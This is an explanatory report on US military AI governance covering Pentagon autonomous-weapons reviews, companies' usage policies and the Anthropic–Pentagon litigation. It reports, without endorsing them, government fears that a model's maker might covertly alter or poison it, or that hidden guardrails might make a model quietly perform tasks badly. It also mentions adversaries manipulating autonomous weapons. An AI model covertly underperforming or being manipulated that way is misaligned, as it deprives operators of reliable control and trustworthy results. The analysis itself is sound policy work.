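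Just Security wants the Pentagon to clarify how the directive's definitions apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders. It thinks the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul, whereas CSIS thinks the revision of the directive will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon. Neither approach would make human approval meaningful, because the directive, like the 2024 ban on final immigration decisions by AI, sets no minimum for human review.

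### What is known about the reviews

The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive and which weapons were involved, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. There is no public list of the weapons that officials have reviewed, approved, rejected or granted a waiver.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though it notes that the Pentagon hasn't directly said so. It also says it knows of no reports that the military has fielded such weapons. The directive's text can't settle whether the military has authorized any, because it permits them with approval, which officials could have given in secret.

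Congress may know more than the public. Defense acts from 2023 and 2024 require the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive and to send them yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Committee members can therefore question officials about particular weapons, but the public can't easily check the answers.

The reviews are likely to become more important as the military buys more autonomous systems. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which leads much of this work, began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. According to CSIS, the group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

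### The overdue revision

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and ordered it to review the text every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or completed an update without releasing it. Withholding an update would be a change from 2023, when the Pentagon cleared the directive for public release.

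Yearly reviews are reasonable for a technology that changes so quickly, but each revision could become an opportunity to remove a safeguard that slows procurement. NSPM-11 also orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials who want faster approvals could describe the senior reviews as such a barrier.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, raised this concern a week after the memorandum. In a letter to Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and requested answers by June 26:

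1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, or as a result of AI targeting recommendations?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to undermine American access to foreign bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into harming friendly troops or civilians?
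4. What safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Has the Pentagon briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often does it do so?
6. Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have staff for this?

The second and third questions describe a less familiar danger. If a poorly tested American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces. An enemy could then gain more from tricking the weapon into attacking the wrong people than from destroying it. This is a strong reason to test weapons thoroughly, even for someone who cares only about how well American forces can fight.

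### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could make the reviews a legal requirement, which the Pentagon couldn't remove by revising its own directive. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that would write the existing review process into law and keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

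The draft also gives that standard more content. Weapons would have to:

- allow operators to supervise them and to intervene or stop an attack
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- operate in compliance with the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.

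These requirements could prohibit some weapons that the directive allows. For example, a radar-hunting munition without a data link may be hard to supervise or stop after launch. If the law applied the first requirement strictly, the Pentagon couldn't field such a munition even if all the senior officials approved it. A looser reading might accept a timer or a geographic limit that ends the attack automatically, but neither would let the operator correct a mistake.

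Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, promoted this language, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). However, a commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved the target, as when a weapon selects its own.

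One provision would ban outright the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It wouldn't cover the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

The draft would create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The repository could be one of the draft's most useful parts, because near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The Pentagon's operational testing office would be legally required to check that weapons work as expected under realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers to do this well.

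The committee's draft largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, the Arms Control Association notes. The provisions largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted them into the draft's main text.

The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that on July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to limit debate on taking it up, short of the 60 votes needed. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong protections. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December, and it was unclear whether the final version would keep the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons. Without those rules,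 the Pentagon could still weaken or abolish the senior reviews by rewriting its directive.

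## The usage policies of AI companies

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. The usage policies of AI companies apply to anyone who uses their models, from students to arms manufacturers, and a company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Four large developers publish the following lists:

- Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the Claude models. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.
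- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover ChatGPT and the company's other services. The current version took effect on November 20, 2026.
- Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers the Google products that refer to it. Google last changed it on December 17, 2024.
- Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that people can download and run themselves. Customers of Meta's online service have a separate policy.

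### Surveillance

Anthropic has the broadest ban on tracking people. Customers may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", whether they watch the person live or analyze data collected earlier. The ban covers people's movements, online activities, communications and associations, even when the information is public. A private investigator who has Claude build a timeline from someone's public posts therefore breaks the policy. Anthropic permits anonymized analysis, journalism and tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account.

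OpenAI prohibits monitoring or profiling people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization". The investigator could argue that public posts are neither private nor sensitive. Most of OpenAI's other entries on privacy follow Article 5 of the EU AI Act but leave out some of its conditions. For example, the EU lets police use live facial recognition in public places for three purposes, but OpenAI never allows it. OpenAI's entry on social scoring bans the "evaluation or classification of individuals based on their social behavior", even if nobody is treated unfairly as a result. Read literally, this would stop a teacher from using ChatGPT to grade class participation. OpenAI almost certainly didn't mean that, so its staff have to apply a limit that the entry doesn't state.

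The companies also differ on emotion recognition. OpenAI bans it only at work and in education, as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does. Anthropic bans it everywhere except for medical or safety reasons, so a call center couldn't use Claude to detect anger in customers' voices, even though Article 5 allows this.

Google addresses surveillance in one line, which prohibits content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent". Meta bans espionage in the Llama 4 policy but doesn't mention surveillance. It also prohibits collecting or inferring sensitive information about people unless the user has a legal right to do so. That exception works much like the qualifier "unlawfully".

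### Weapons

Anthropic bans using Claude to design, produce or test weapons, including legal ones. The word "illegally" limits only the entry on acquiring, selling and transferring weapons. A hunting-rifle manufacturer therefore can't use Claude to design its rifles, but a shop can use Claude to help sell them lawfully. The policy also bans software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". That probably rules out a program that ranks targets for an officer to approve, a type of program that the Pentagon's directive exempts from senior review.

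OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes "weapons development, procurement, or use". The word "procurement" makes the prohibition considerably broader, since a police force might need OpenAI's permission to get help writing a tender for new pistols.

Google's policy has no entry on weapons. It prohibits violence, violent extremism and illegal activity, but a licensed arms manufacturer doesn't obviously engage in any of these.

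Meta's Llama 4 policy bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and, separately, guns. These entries come under a heading about activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". An army accountant who uses Llama for payroll could therefore argue that the ban doesn't apply, but an engineer working on missiles couldn't.

### Automated decisions about people

Anthropic allows Claude to make recommendations in areas such as employment, credit, housing and public benefits, under two conditions. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it, and the person affected must learn that AI was involved. Where the law permits, some decisions that wholly favor the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full, don't need review. The exception makes sense because a wrongful approval is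 much less likely to harm people than a wrongful refusal.

The policy sets no minimum review time, but the word "meaningfully" makes it stricter than the American framework's ban on final immigration decisions by AI. An official could comply with that ban by approving the AI's recommendations without real scrutiny.

OpenAI forbids the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" but doesn't define "human review". Google requires "human supervision" of decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk domains. Supervision could mean less than review, since a manager who checks a sample of decisions each week arguably supervises the system. Meta's Llama 4 policy has no rule on human involvement, but it bans discrimination and other unlawful or harmful conduct in employment, credit and housing.

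The following table applies the four lists to particular uses.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a legal hunting rifle | Banned | Banned unless OpenAI grants an exception | Not mentioned | Banned |
| Advising police on whom to investigate | Banned | Allowed with OpenAI's approval and human review | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Rejecting applicants for an apartment | Allowed if a qualified person reviews each rejection and applicants know about the AI | Allowed with human review | Allowed with human supervision | Allowed without review, but discrimination banned |
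| Running a city's power grid | Probably allowed with human control and independent safety limits | Allowed with human review | Not mentioned | Banned |

Anthropic's policy probably allows ordinary work on the power grid, but its wording is inconsistent. The main prohibition covers only attacks on critical infrastructure and interference with it, while a later reminder says the policy prohibits "actions related to" critical infrastructure. A cautious utility would ask Anthropic before relying on the narrower wording.

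### How a policy binds customers

Customers can accept a usage policy without signing anything. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), using the service is enough. According to a copy on ConductAtlas, customers agree to Meta's terms for its online models by clicking a button or using any part of the service. Those terms incorporate a separate acceptable use policy.

Many people use a model through another company's product. Suppose a software company buys access to Claude from a cloud provider, builds a scheduling assistant on it, and sells the assistant to a hospital. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone in this chain, including the hospital's staff. But a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and the staff may never have seen Anthropic's terms. The software company therefore needs to put the restrictions into its own contract with the hospital. Meta explicitly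 requires developers to bind their users to its terms and holds developers responsible for any breach.

If the hospital breaks the rules, Anthropic's strongest remedy is to cut off the software company. That gives the company a good reason to watch its customers, but it could also deprive dozens of other hospitals of a service they were using properly.

Resellers that give customers direct access to models from many companies are a bigger problem, because a model's developer may not know who is sending the requests. OpenAI has required these resellers to get its approval since November 20, 2026, but apps that merely contain an OpenAI model don't need it. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale. Meta also began requiring written permission for resale in September, according to ConductAtlas.

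### Models that anyone can download

The Llama license permits use of the model only by people who follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which lists the prohibited uses. Users also promise not to let others break the policy.

Meta has little chance of noticing when someone breaks its usage policy with a downloaded model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says the company can't see what people type into the model or what it produces, unless they send it to Meta or publish it. Meta asks the public to report violations by email, but people outside an organization rarely know which model it runs on its own computers.

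Even if Meta finds a breach, it can't switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's machine. The user can also retrain the model not to refuse requests. A lawsuit may work against a large company with assets and a reputation to lose, but it is close to useless against an anonymous user or a foreign army. When Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies in November 2024, TechRadar noted that researchers had already found evidence of its use for defense in China.

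Google and Meta have since released models without such lists. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* prohibited certain uses of its earlier downloadable models. But *Gemma 4* (2026) announces that the new generation comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't restrict how people use the software. Google's reason is that developers already understand the license and can build on the models more easily.

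Meta did the same in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model that runs on a home computer. The model's page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists as out of scope only uses that break the law or that the Apache license prohibits. It also refers to a usage policy, but the link is an empty placeholder. Listing more forbidden uses would probably make little legal difference, because documents like this are not enforceable contracts, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* explains, and licenses don't generally refer to them.

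Using Llama 4 to design a missile guidance system breaks Meta's rules, but using Muse Glimmer does not. Meta gives up little practical control by dropping the ban, because the ban was rarely enforceable. But it loses a clear rule that large, law-abiding companies might have followed without enforcement, and a legal basis for suing companies that broke it.

### Who decides what the words mean

Company staff settle most doubtful cases. OpenAI's staff review national security and law enforcement projects before work begins, looking at the customer, the proposed use and the safeguards. Meta invites researchers and government agencies to email a description of a prohibited or unclear use and considers each request separately. Google may make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, but doesn't explain in its policy who weighs the two or how to apply. Anthropic may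 negotiate different restrictions with governments, and its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected agencies.

Customers can rely on published guidance more safely than on private answers because everyone gets the same interpretation. A short example in that guidance clarifies more cases than another synonym in the policy would. Meta explains, for instance, that an electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid but may use it for work unrelated to operating the grid, even if the government has registered the company as an operator of critical infrastructure.

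Companies sometimes explain how they interpret their rules only when outsiders ask. In a statement that Amnesty International published in June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its ban on illegal activity covered "mass domestic surveillance". That interpretation might have allowed a surveillance program that a legislature had authorized. OpenAI's newer policy refers to principles under which the company will not support mass domestic surveillance, and the summary of those principles doesn't limit that commitment to illegal programs.

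The quickest enforcement happens when the model itself refuses a request. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized this document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. The change may help models handle such cases, but it makes refusals harder for customers to predict.

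A model's refusal doesn't prove that the customer broke the usage policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* gives the example of developers who train models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text. Anthropic likewise says that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". A customer can also break the policy with an answer that the model gave without refusing.

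### From suspicion to appeal

Companies usually start with software that scans for signs of misuse. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google automatically scans developers' use of its Gemini models, and staff look into projects that repeatedly seem suspicious.

If Google confirms a violation, it notifies the user, who can appeal through a link in the notice. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the AI products or on the user's whole Google account. Restricting the whole account is a severe penalty for someone who keeps their email and family photographs there.

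Anthropic can act sooner because it needs only to "suspect" that a customer may have broken the policy. It may then warn the customer, slow down or limit their access, suspend it or end it. The November 2026 wording added the option to warn. OpenAI threatens loss of access "or other penalties" and promises to correct mistakes on appeal. It also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse.

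An AI company can reasonably act on suspicion when someone seems to be breaking into a hospital's computers, since a full investigation could take longer than the attack. This is harder to justify when a small business loses its main software because a journalist's or nurse's question looked dangerous. The company that imposed the penalty also decides the appeal, without independent review.

OpenAI publishes reports on the networks of accounts it removes, and described more than 40 of them between February 2024 and October 2025. A network can have a handful of accounts or hundreds, and the figure excludes ordinary users who lost access for other reasons. It shows that the company enforces its policy against organized groups, but not what share of violations it catches.

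In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that monitored social media for protests in Western countries against the Chinese government. The users claimed to send the tool's findings to Chinese authorities, which OpenAI couldn't confirm. The tool apparently ran on a version of Meta's Llama. OpenAI could cut off the users' access to ChatGPT, but neither company could shut down the copy of Llama that did the monitoring.

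### How the lists have changed

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses by name. It removed these words in a rewrite that kept a ban on developing or using weapons. In its changelog, OpenAI described the change as making the policies "clearer" and adding guidance for particular services, without mentioning the military. The public learned of the removal two days later, when The Intercept reported it.

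OpenAI said its old wording had left it unclear whether the policy allowed national security work that fitted the company's mission, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency DARPA secure open-source software. This justifies permitting cybersecurity work for a military customer, but an exception for defensive work would have been enough. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that the company had replaced a clear prohibition with flexible language that emphasized compliance with the law.

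OpenAI made its next major changes in October 2025, when it adopted a single list for all its products, and in October 2026. The 2026 revision incorporated the company's national security principles, which it had prepared with help from David Kris, a former senior Justice Department official. The revision also replaced high-stakes "decisions" with high-stakes "actions". An AI agent's court filing or money transfer now needs human review if it materially affects someone, even if nobody would call it a decision.

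In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This pledge, its best-known, was separate from its policy for users. Google dropped both commitments on February 4, 2025, and Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International criticized the decision. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Their argument supports working with democratic governments, but it doesn't show that Google had to give up every specific limit on that work.

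Google's rules for users also changed more than the company acknowledged. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the December 2024 rewrite introduced no new policies. But its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) had prohibited automated decisions affecting people's rights without mentioning human supervision. A bank that compared the two texts would reasonably conclude that Google had begun to allow such decisions under human supervision. Google may always have applied the rule more leniently than it was written, in which case customers who took the old text literally were needlessly cautious.

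Anthropic has changed who must follow its rules on important decisions. It introduced the rules in 2024 and in August 2025 limited them to products that consumers use directly. Since November 2026 they have applied to anyone who uses Claude for a high-risk recommendation. They now clearly cover an employer who ranks applicants with Claude, even if the applicants never see its output. Anthropic also rewrote its surveillance rules in August 2025, but said this did not change what they allowed.

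Meta made the largest exception to its public list of prohibited uses without changing the list. In November 2024 it offered Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, although the list banned military uses. One of Meta's examples was a project with Oracle to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose problems faster. The Llama 4 policy, released the following year, still contains the ban, so someone who reads only the policy would misunderstand what Meta allows.

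### What companies disclose about enforcement

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* examined the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. It also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce them. Companies publish their restrictions because customers have to agree to them, but they have little to gain from publishing their mistakes in enforcing them.

More recent research suggests that openness has declined. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by academic researchers, down from 58 in 2024. The score covers many subjects besides enforcement, such as training data and computing power, but the researchers counted the use and effects of models after release among the areas where companies disclosed least.

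Companies have some good reasons to keep enforcement details secret. Explaining in detail how they detect misuse would help people evade detection, and publishing individual cases could expose innocent customers. Neither reason prevents a company from publishing how many accounts it suspended under each entry in its policy, how many customers appealed and how many won. With those numbers, outsiders could see whether a company enforces its ban on surveillance at all or mostly removes spammers.

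Outsiders can't easily test enforcement. OpenAI's list of prohibited uses includes "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids people to bypass its safeguards without permission. A researcher who wants to test whether a company would notice a forbidden surveillance project must therefore get the company's permission first or risk losing access.

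## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two contract limits

Anthropic can agree to special restrictions with governments, and by January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon was already looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic refused to drop these two limits, the Trump administration told every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon also designated it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage.

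On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided most of the case in Anthropic's favor, in an order that describes the events in detail. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second Pentagon designation, made under a different law. Neither ruling gives an AI company a right to limit how the military uses its model.

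### Limits that depended on the customer

After Anthropic supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it couldn't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for use. Lin therefore found that the two limits were purely contractual.

If a Pentagon analyst had used Claude to reconstruct the movements of a million Americans, the model might have refused. If it hadn't, Anthropic would have learned of the project only from a whistleblower, a contractor or the press. The company could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next model, but the analyst would already have had the results.

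The Pentagon had used Claude under these limits since 2024 without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two limits.

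Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft clauses from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. One part, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. This turned a demand on Anthropic into a rule for all vendors and left Michael less room to make an exception.

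In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

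Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and cutting it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

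Events then moved quickly:

- February 26: Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.
- February 27: President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. His post appeared at 3:47 p.m., before the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".
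- March 2: Michael completed a four-page memo giving reasons for the designation.
- March 3: Hegseth formally made the designation.
- March 4: Anthropic received the letter. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."
- March 5: The Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

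Lin's order doesn't quote the draft that Michael thought was close to agreement, so it isn't clear which side had made concessions. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

### The phone call in the middle of an operation

In his memo, Michael accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He explained this in a declaration to the court on March 24, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 4 meeting that it would have to "call Anthropic in real time" for an exception to one of the two limits.

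If Michael described the offer correctly, it would have made the limits more flexible, since Anthropic could approve a use it would otherwise have banned. But it would also have given the company a say in particular operations. If missiles were approaching a base and the fastest available defense relied on Claude to choose which ones to intercept, the commander would have to reach someone at Anthropic, describe a classified situation and wait for an answer from a person with no military responsibility. A flat ban would be easier to plan around, because the commander would know in advance to use another system.

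In his memo, Michael also called the usage limits themselves an attempt to gain an "operational veto", which overstates Anthropic's power. A commander who ignored a limit or skipped the call would have broken the contract, but Anthropic couldn't have switched off the model. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage limits. The Pentagon still had good reason to object to the call, since a military that intends to honor its contracts can't treat a promise to make it as optional. The two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance, such as defense against incoming missiles, or let a senior Pentagon official grant them and inform Anthropic afterwards.

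Michael's second complaint was that, in a conversation with a software vendor during an earlier operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. The government's records don't show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

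### The case for letting the government decide

Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer for how the military uses force, but they don't elect the managers of an AI company. The Constitution, federal statutes, the law of war and the Pentagon's own directives already restrict what commanders may do, and a vendor that adds further limits is making public policy through a sales contract. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

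The military also faces a practical problem, because it buys software from hundreds of companies and many products contain another company's model. If every developer set its own limits, an officer planning a mission would have to know which models were in which systems and what each company meant by words like "mass" or "autonomous". The limits could also change when a company changed its management or its views. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to Lin's decision on these grounds. He thinks it gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses".

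The government also argued, according to Lawfare, that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to enforce the company's private morality, and that these could endanger troops and civilians. The government can read a contract clause, but a model trained to avoid certain tasks might do them badly without anyone knowing why.

### The case for letting the maker set limits

Anthropic defended its weapons limit on grounds of reliability, with Amodei telling the Pentagon that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude wasn't safe for lethal autonomous warfare. Manufacturers often restrict how customers use a product because they know how it fails, and buyers don't usually see this as an attack on their authority. A general's legal authority to order a strike doesn't make the model better at telling soldiers from civilians. A promise to obey the law wouldn't have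 kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, because Directive 3000.09 allows them with approval.

Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that the law is out of date. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon could have Claude combine millions of legally purchased records into detailed accounts of people's lives until Congress or a court intervened.

The argument about weapons would no longer hold if models became reliable enough. The Pentagon also runs its own tests of Claude, using prompts that resemble its real work, so Anthropic isn't the only one that knows how the model fails. A shared testing standard might have met the company's concern about reliability better than a flat ban. The argument about surveillance, by contrast, gets stronger as models improve. The Pentagon was right that the dispute wasn't purely technical, since Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits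 would "contradict our deeply held values".

A company can refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, and a government can buy elsewhere, so these arguments don't have to lead to a confrontation. The lawsuits arose because the administration did much more than switch suppliers.

### Retaliation for public criticism

Anthropic sued on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26, and in August she decided the case without a trial because the important facts weren't in dispute.

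Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To win this claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that this speech was a substantial reason for the government's measures, and that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

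Lin relied heavily on the administration's words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company's risk level had risen. The private negotiations, by contrast, had stayed polite.

The government replied that the real cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract terms, and that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. The February 24 meeting supports this, since Hegseth tied the designation to the contract deadline there, two days before Amodei's announcement. Lin was unconvinced, partly because nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and it was already in the news by February 24. She also noted that the government feared Anthropic might secretly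 alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that fear was justified, accepting the terms wouldn't have made the company any safer to deal with.

The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence of punishment than their timing. Concern about a weapon system doesn't explain why the agency that regulates housing finance had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold boots to the Pentagon couldn't buy a Claude subscription. Anthropic heard from more than a hundred worried business customers and estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

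### A hearing that could have corrected a mistake

Lin also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional rule that it must normally give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away something they have a right to. Although Anthropic had no right to a particular contract, it had a right to compete for federal work without being officially labeled a danger to the country.

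Michael's main fear in his memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The company can't do this, because it has no access to the model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic could have explained this in one meeting, but it didn't see the memo until after it had sued. The government later stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. That risk wasn't urgent, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and could have heard from the company first.

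### What the statute means by a supply chain risk

Hegseth had used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which comes from a 2010 law that Congress passed out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system. Lin concluded that Congress had covert acts in mind. Openly insisting on a contract term is quite different, even if the Pentagon finds the company stubborn.

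The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The Secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. Hegseth stated that none were available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's own rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

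The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis. Lin also thought the official reasons were a pretext, because officials prepared them after Hegseth announced the result and the government kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. She cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model by April.

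### What the judge did not decide

Lin didn't rule on whether Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, whether existing surveillance law was adequate, or whether the two limits were sensible. She didn't need to, because a company's speech is protected even if its arguments are bad.

She repeatedly stated that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. It can lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, make "any lawful use" a condition of every future purchase and hire a competitor that agrees. The case therefore left Hegseth's January memorandum unchanged. The First Amendment protected Anthropic's freedom to explain and defend its limits but didn't require anyone to accept them.

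Lin wrote that the law already barred the government from canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, which is one limit on its freedom to choose. When Lin asked at the hearing whether officials could do this, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. In practice, a company might struggle to prove such a motive, because officials who don't disclose it can usually cite price, performance or contract terms.

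Lin did, however, reject Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company or hadn't acted at all. She did not rule on its argument that the measures unconstitutionally discriminated against its viewpoint.

### The second designation

The Pentagon had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company can contest an exclusion under that law by petitioning the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed its petition on the same day it sued in California.

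On April 8, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered Anthropic's petition. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

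On September 25, the same two judges formed the majority in a 2–1 ruling for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also found no constitutional violation.

The two cases differ in several ways:

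| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
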